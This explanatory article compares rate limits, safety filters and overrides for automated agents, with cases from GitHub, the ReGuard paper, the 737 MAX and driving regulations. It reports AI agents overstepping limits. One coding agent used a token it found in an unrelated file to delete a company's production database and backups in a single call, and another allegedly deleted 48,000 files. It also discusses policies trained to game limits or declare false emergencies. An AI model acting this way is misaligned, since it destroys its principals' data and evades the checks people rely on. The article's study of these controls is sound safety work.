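GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* covers agents that run automatically on software projects, and some of its limits are meant to stop runaway growth in the number of agents. If each agent could start three more, the fourth generation would contain 81 agents. GitHub's default allows a workflow to assign only one, so each generation contains one agent. This cap reduces the growth factor from 3 to 1, which matters far more than slowing the growth would.

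GitHub also inserts a fixed ten-second delay between agent assignments, which prevents bursts but leaves little time for a person to react. Companies can require human approval for sensitive operations. An optional cap limits how often each user can start a workflow. Unless an administrator changes the default, the cap exempts anyone with permission to write to the project, so it doesn't restrict the accounts that can do the most damage.

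A cost limit can prevent harm incidentally, for instance by cutting off an agent that is sending thousands of emails. But people set cost limits to control spending, and such a limit is unlikely to stop a single harmful call, which costs almost nothing.

### Replacing an unsafe action instead of refusing it

When a limit blocks an agent's call, doing nothing can be dangerous, as it would be for a car on a winding road. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) treat this as a control problem and train a safety filter that substitutes a recovery action.

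They start from a margin ℓ(s), the distance between the current state s and failure. For a car this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent it is the money left in the budget. The value of a situation is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to stay safe from then on:

V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(s_t)).

If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. Before each action, the filter estimates what V would be if the action went ahead. If the estimate is positive, the action runs. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the action with the highest value. This resembles the trolley's backup controller, but the filter learns from simulated outcomes and uses text descriptions instead of equations of motion.

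The filter, ReGuard, is a small language model with 1 billion parameters. In the main test, a model had to steer a simulated car past obstacles using only a written description of the scene. Each model in this table controlled the car throughout.

| Model | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with full access to the car's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same-sized model, trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
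| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The larger models were not trained for the task and are now out of date, so a current one might do better. ReGuard also tends to overestimate how often it can recover. It flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery would fail.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter around other driving models and compared it with a filter that stops when it predicts an immediate failure. The stopping filter had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash, and it got no more cars to the goal. Giving it a good recovery policy barely helped because it looked only one step ahead, and by the time it predicted a failure, the car often had no safe action left.

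The shopping test is closer to what office agents do. An agent had to bring a cart's total under $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the same model without the training succeeded with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, so a capable model may not need special training for this kind of task. With eight carts, a difference of two isn't strong evidence either way.

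In the third test, the model could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. ReGuard's advice reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4%, and from 67.8% to 57.1% when the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent. Pandya and colleagues had told ReGuard the right manoeuvre in advance, so the test mostly measured how well it could persuade the driver.

The method needs a simulator that shows which actions end badly, and each filter covers one fixed definition of failure. Car simulators are easy enough to build, but it is much harder to simulate a company's servers, passwords and backups accurately enough to show which command will destroy the business.

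### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It did this with an access token it found in an unrelated file and a single request, which took nine seconds.

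PocketOS's live database and its backups were on the same volume. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the lost data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

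Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Deletions made on Railway's website took effect only after 48 hours and could be undone until then, but those made through its programming interface took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a database this way on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

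| Limit | Would it have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|
| Cap on calls per minute | No, one call was enough |
| Token or spending budget | No |
| Approval rule in an agent gateway | Only if the agent couldn't reach Railway any other way |
| Approval rule at Railway | Yes, if the agent couldn't give the approval itself |
| Token that could change only web domains | Yes |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | Yes, if someone noticed in time |

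Crane lists the lack of a rate limit among Railway's failures, but any rate limit above zero, or a cooling-off period between deletions, would still have allowed the first deletion. The written safety rules that PocketOS had given the agent were at best a soft limit.

An approval rule in a gateway like Amazon's might have failed too, because the agent sent its request straight to Railway with a token it found on disk. Knight had a similar gap between its controls and the market. A limit is most reliable at the last point before the action takes effect, which here was Railway's interface.

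The token was the other weak point. PocketOS had created it to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict it. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A restricted token would have stopped the deletion no matter how fast the agent worked.

The 48-hour delay comes closest to what a rate limiter does for a drug dose. A deletion has no size that can be increased gradually, but its permanent effect can be delayed long enough for someone to step in. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so even a one-hour delay would probably have been enough, though the customers' systems might still have gone down for a while.

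A cap on volume works when an agent does its damage in many small steps. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code, another coding agent, deleted files at that rate, which is about 470 a second. A limit of 200 an hour would have blocked further deletions in less than half a second. The limiter would have to count files rather than commands, because one command can delete an entire folder. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells AI security products, lists 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved.

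Deletion is fairly easy to delay, because keeping data for another two days costs little. A share order or an urgent payment loses much of its value if it is delayed that long, so the designer has to rely more on budgets, approvals and narrow permissions for those actions.

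## Which failures do rate limits miss, and what can be added?

An agent can do harm even if all its actions stay within the rate limit. A saturated control surface can turn corrections into an oscillation, a slow-acting drug can keep building up after the dose stops rising, and a software agent can delete a database with one call. The additions needed depend on the failure, and most require information that the limiter doesn't have.

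### Small steps add up

The infusion pump can raise its dose by 0.05 every five minutes, so 20 permitted steps take it from off to full flow in 100 minutes. The limiter treats a rise from 0.95 to 1.00 the same as a rise from 0 to 0.05.

A cumulative budget fixes this, but the designer has to decide what the budget counts. The settings below are illustrative.

| Budget added to the rate limit | Fastest climb from 0 to 1.0 |
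|---|---|
| None | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Net change of at most 0.2 in any two hours | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Total movement of at most 0.5 in any 24 hours | 24 hours 50 minutes |
| At most 0.2 away from the last dose a nurse approved | Needs four approvals |

A budget that renews with time only slows the climb further. If the budget counts total movement, harmless changes also use it up. A dose that alternates between 0.50 and 0.55 uses up 0.5 in 50 minutes with no net change, and the pump then can't respond to the patient at all. Measuring change from the last approved dose avoids both problems, provided the nurse examines the patient before approving.

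### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 189 and 157 people. Both times, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines made the control column feel too light at high angles of attack. When the angle seemed too high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail.

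Each movement was limited and fairly slow. Bellamy (2019) reports a maximum of 2.5 degrees per command. Boeing's safety assessment gave up to 0.81 degrees for three seconds of movement, or 0.27 degrees per second. At that speed, a full command takes about nine seconds.

MCAS could start again after the pilots stopped it. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety investigators, explains that the pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control column, but doing so also reset MCAS. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The designers had assumed that pilots would always trim the aircraft all the way back to neutral. According to the US regulator's review, FAA (2020), a pilot's input of any length triggered the reset, and the size of the next command didn't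 depend on where the stabiliser already was.

Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots undo 2 degrees. The error grows by half a degree per cycle, so after five cycles it equals one full uncorrected command. The FAA found that repeated commands moved the stabiliser so far that the pilots couldn't compensate with the elevator alone. A per-command limit doesn't cap the total movement because it resets, and here the pilots' own partial corrections reset it.

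Boeing's safety assessment considered only the three-second movement, not the full 2.5 degrees or several activations in a row, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). AirInsight reproduces the investigators' finding that repeated activations without enough correction would drive the stabiliser to its maximum deflection. Bellamy adds that the assessment classed unintended movement as "Major", a rating that exempted it from further analysis.

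The redesign added two limits. MCAS may now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can't activate again until the angle has fallen. This caps how often it activates, and the reset no longer depends on the pilots. MCAS also stops moving the stabiliser at a point that leaves the pilots enough elevator movement to control the aircraft, which limits the total movement however many commands produce it.

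### A faulty sensor or a wrong objective

MCAS acted on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which on the Indonesian aircraft was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated. A sensor with a constant error can make a policy move smoothly and steadily in the wrong direction, and the limiter cannot distinguish this from a sensible adjustment.

The usual remedy is to compare independent sensors. The revised MCAS stops using its two sensors' readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. This doesn't show which sensor is wrong, but the aircraft can fly without MCAS. An infusion pump can't stop if the patient depends on the drug, so it needs either a third sensor to help identify the faulty one or a dose that is safe to hold while a nurse investigates. Comparing sensors also misses errors too small to exceed the threshold.

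More sensors don't help if the objective is wrong. Suppose someone sets the pump's target blood pressure to 95 mm Hg instead of 65. The sensors all give matching readings, the dose rises by permitted steps, and each new reading shows the patient getting closer to the target. A check can catch this error only if it measures something other than what the policy is trying to achieve. The heart-failure trial had such checks, on potassium and kidney function.

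In either case, a rate limit only gives people more time to notice. The FAA decided that this kind of protection wasn't enough for the 737 MAX. It required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the pilots carry out an emergency procedure.

### One step across a threshold

A small change in the action can have a large effect. The push that jams the crate in the corridor doesn't break a rate limit, and neither does the pump's first dose for a patient with a severe allergy.

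Smaller steps don't necessarily help. Suppose a drug causes permanent damage above some threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Raising the dose to 0.4 has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold, whether the pump takes one step or 80. Small steps reduce only how far the dose overshoots. That helps if the damage grows with the overshoot, but not if crossing the threshold does all the damage.

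Checks between steps help if a milder sign comes first, such as a rash before a severe skin reaction. Without one, the checks show where the threshold is only after the dose has crossed it.

If the designer knows where the threshold is, a barrier filter can keep the system away from it. If not, the best remedy is usually to learn more before acting. A company can first run an agent's command on a copy of its database, and a doctor can test for an allergy. If no test exists, the designer can require approval for irreversible actions or delay their permanent effects, as Railway now does with deletions.

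### Agents that move together

Suppose a city has 10,000 home batteries, and each may change its output by at most 0.1 kilowatts per minute. If each battery independently raises or lowers its output by that amount, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically changes by about 10 kilowatts per minute. If all the batteries respond to the same price signal by changing their output in the same direction, the total changes by 1,000 kilowatts per minute.

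Even a weak correlation matters. If each of N agents changes its action by δ and any two changes have correlation ρ, the typical size of the total change is

δ·√(N·(1 + (N − 1)·ρ)).

With a correlation of 0.01, the batteries' total changes by about 100 kilowatts per minute, ten times as much as with no correlation. Copies of one policy that read the same signal have a correlation close to 1.

Other agents can also cause harm by coordinating against one that behaves safely. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a method that restricts a robot to actions that satisfy its safety constraints at the current step. Its developers explain that this doesn't ensure long-term safety. They give the example of an animal that avoids each predator at every step while the predators together drive it into a trap.

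The natural remedy is to limit the total change. The battery operator could cap it at 100 kilowatts per minute by giving each battery a fixed share of 0.01, but then a single battery couldn't respond quickly when needed, even if the others were idle. A shared allowance that each battery draws from as needed is more flexible, but the batteries then need reliable communication. Exchanges limit the price itself, whoever is trading, so they don't have to divide an allowance.

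Random delays can also help by spreading a sudden joint change over several minutes. They don't reduce its eventual size.

### A policy that searches inside the limit

Random errors tend to cancel over time as well. If the pump's policy is faulty and each step is equally likely to go up or down, the chance of 20 upward steps in a row is about one in a million. If the policy earns more reward at the highest dose, it will take those 20 steps every time. The rate limit is the same in both cases, but tests with random faults would make it look far safer than it is.

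Training favours whatever earns reward, so if a harmful sequence of small steps earns more than a safe one, the policy will tend to learn it, even without any intent to harm. A policy with many actuators can also coordinate small changes across all of them, and these add up, as the batteries' changes do when they move together.

The search undermines claims based on typical behaviour, but the delay that a rate limit guarantees still holds because it is a worst-case bound. To find out how much harm the limits allow, a tester can train a second policy in simulation to do as much damage as possible within them, then use the result to set the cumulative budget.

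### The same objection to KL budgets

Developers apply a similar idea to training. They start from a policy they know to be safe and let training move away from it only a little at a time, as measured by KL divergence. The objection is that this limit may protect against random changes but not against an optimiser, because an unsafe policy may be very close to the safe one and might behave differently only in a few rare situations.

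The size of the problem can be calculated. Suppose the safe policy causes a catastrophe in a fraction p of runs, where p is one in a million, and a new policy causes one in a fraction q. If the KL budget for a whole run is K, then q must satisfy

q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

For K = 0.01, the largest possible q is about 1 in 640. The budget does limit q, but an optimiser could stay within the budget and still make the catastrophe about 1,600 times as likely.

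Small steps can add up here too. If each training update gets a new budget of 0.01, measured from the previous policy, about a dozen updates can raise the catastrophe rate to one run in two. The resulting policy has a KL divergence of at least 6.2 from the original, so a budget measured from a fixed reference point would prevent this change. This is the same remedy as measuring the pump's dose from the last one a nurse approved.

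One reply to the objection is that raising the stakes gradually is safer than the realistic alternative, which is suddenly giving a new system control over something dangerous and unprecedented. Critics can agree and still doubt that developers will always be able to raise the stakes gradually.

Another reply is that a small KL budget may leave less room for dangerous surprises if fine-tuning changes few of a language model's concepts. Developers first pretrain the model on large amounts of text, which teaches it most of its concepts without giving it much in the way of goals. Fine-tuning then makes it better at pursuing goals. But fine-tuning probably puts the most pressure on the concepts closest to the model's goals, and those concepts matter most for safety. How much they change is an empirical question. The reply also becomes weaker the more of a model's training consists of pursuing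 long tasks.

### Emergencies need speed

All the additions so far make the agent slower or more restricted, but when a patient's blood pressure collapses, acting too slowly is the danger. Designers can relax the limit in three ways.

An asymmetric limit allows faster changes in one direction, which helps only while that direction remains the safe one.

A state-dependent limit changes with the situation. For example, the pump's permitted change per step could be

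δ = 0.05 + 0.02·max(0, 65 − P),

where P is the blood pressure in mm Hg. At a pressure of 65 or more, the limit is the usual 0.05. At 45 it is 0.45, so the pump can reach 0.8 in two steps. The weakness is that a faulty sensor that reads 45 loosens the limit just as much as a real collapse.

An override suspends the limit altogether when a condition holds. The rules for automated driving use both state-dependent limits and overrides.

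### How the driving rules treat emergencies

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive a car on motorways without continuous input from the driver. It sets different limits for different situations:

| Situation | Limit |
|---|---|
| Changing lanes | Aim for no more than 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration beyond what the curve of the road produces |
| Braking during a change into a regular lane | At most 2 m/s², with exceptions such as an imminent collision |
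| Stopping because the driver hasn't responded | Aim for no more than 4 m/s² of braking, with brief exceptions |
| Imminent collision | Full braking if necessary, evasive steering, or both |

A collision counts as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent it. For a car travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle, the remaining distance must be at most about v²/10, or 77 metres at 100 km/h. The condition therefore depends on measurable facts about the car and the obstacle, much like the trolley's stopping distance.

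UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver-assistance systems, where the driver remains responsible. It limits braking and acceleration to what the driver and surrounding traffic can manage, but allows the system to brake harder if safety requires it. There is no such exception for acceleration.

The same regulation contains a true rate limit, on sideways jerk, which is how fast sideways acceleration changes. Averaged over half a second, sideways jerk may not exceed 5 m/s³. Sideways acceleration can therefore change by at most 2.5 m/s² in any half second, but all of that change can come at once. This means averaging can make a rate limit irrelevant to short manoeuvres. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) applies the same jerk limit to automated lane changes, which may add at most 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration in either direction. The car could switch at once from the maximum one way to the maximum the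 other, a change of 2 m/s², without breaking the jerk limit.

Regulation 79 has separate rules for emergency steering. The system may intervene only if it detects a risk of collision, and it must not steer the car off the road, across a lane marking (except to return to its own lane) or into another road user. On a side with no lane marking, the car may move over by at most 0.75 metres.

Even such a small movement takes too long under the normal limit. A car limited to 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration takes 1.7 seconds to move 0.75 metres sideways and stop moving sideways. At 100 km/h, it travels 48 metres in that time. With an illustrative limit of 5 m/s², it takes 0.8 seconds and travels 22 metres.

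A designer can also relax a limit for a fixed time. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020) records a proposal to let automated steering exceed its lateral acceleration limit of 3 m/s² by 40% for up to two seconds, in case a bend was sharper than expected. If a car needs 4.2 m/s² to follow a bend but is limited to 3 m/s², it drifts 2.4 metres outwards in two seconds, enough to leave its lane. The Netherlands' representative opposed the proposal, and its sponsors withdrew it.

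In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafts relied more on manufacturers' safety management, safety cases and monitoring of cars in use than on tests with fixed pass marks. Manufacturers will presumably have to justify more of their own emergency thresholds.

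### Who may trigger an override?

If the policy can declare an emergency, it can bypass its own rate limit. A faulty policy may declare one by mistake, and training may teach it to do so whenever speed earns more reward. The emergency trigger should therefore come from a separate detector, preferably with its own sensor, or from a person.

People make mistakes too, and the driving rules don't always let them override the system. Under Regulation 79, a driver must be able to overpower emergency steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms. Under Regulation 157, a driver can normally take over by steering or braking, but the system may reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. It may also delay switching off until the danger has passed. This is safer only if the system is more likely than the driver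 to be right at that moment, and the system detects the danger with the same sensors it uses to drive.

The 737 MAX shows the danger of weakening a person's override. On other 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupts any nose-down command to the stabiliser. KNKT explains that Boeing disabled this interruption while MCAS was active because MCAS had to push the nose down while the pilots were pulling back. The pilots could still use the trim switches, but those also reset MCAS.

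### When an override fires wrongly

Real emergencies are rare, so even a good detector can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses once in 1,000 hours of pump use, and a detector checks for this every five minutes. If it gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks, it will average 1.2 false alarms for every real collapse.

Requiring two detectors to agree almost eliminates false alarms if their errors are independent. At the same error rate, both would be wrong simultaneously about once every 8 million hours. But if each detects 95% of real collapses, the pair detects only about 90%. A fault that affects both detectors, such as a problem in a shared line, also removes most of the benefit.

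Regulation 79 includes a test for false alarms. The car drives towards a plastic sheet less than 3 millimetres thick, which contrasts with the road but poses no danger, and passes if the emergency steering doesn't activate. The test catches one plausible mistake, but it can't show that false alarms are rare. Being 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 different harmless situations without an intervention.

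False alarms are hard to rule out, so it makes sense to limit the damage they can do. Regulation 79 does this by keeping emergency steering within the lane and letting the driver overpower it. The pump's override could allow one jump of up to 0.3, after which the normal limit applies until a nurse confirms the emergency. If the dose is 0.2 and the alarm is false, the dose rises to 0.5, still below the harmful level of 0.7. If the alarm is real and the patient needs 0.8, the dose reaches that level in 30 minutes even if no nurse responds, compared with an hour under the normal limit alone.

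The override also needs a safe way to reset. If it resets automatically, repeated false alarms can add up as MCAS's commands did. Requiring a person to reset it prevents this, but leaves the patient without fast help if a second emergency comes before anyone arrives.

### How the four methods compare

The table's entries follow from how each method works, not from an experiment that tested all four on the same failures.

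| Failure | Rate limit | Barrier filter | Impact penalty | Constrained MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps add up | Misses it, because each step is permitted | Stops it if the barrier covers the total | Discourages it, but a large enough reward outweighs the penalty | Limits it on average if the cost depends on the total |
| Faulty sensor | Only delays the harm | Misses it if the safety margin comes from the same sensor | Misses it if the predictions use the same sensor | Helps only if training included similar faults |
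| Wrong objective | Only delays the harm | Stops the dangers the designer listed | May discourage harm nobody listed | Helps if the cost covers what the reward left out |
| One step crosses a threshold | Misses it, because one permitted step is enough | Stops it if the designer knows the threshold | Discourages it if the model predicts the loss | Allows rare crossings within the budget |
| Agents move together | Misses it, because it limits each agent separately | Misses it unless the filter covers the whole group | May miss it, because each agent's own effect is small | Helps if the agents train with a shared cost |
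| Search inside the limit | Guarantees only the delay | Holds if the model is right, but the search may find its errors | The search may find effects the penalty doesn't measure | The search may find harm the cost doesn't measure |
| Emergency needs speed | Makes it worse by slowing the response | Allows fast actions that keep the system in the safe set | May discourage a rescue that changes a lot | Allows fast actions if their expected cost fits the budget |
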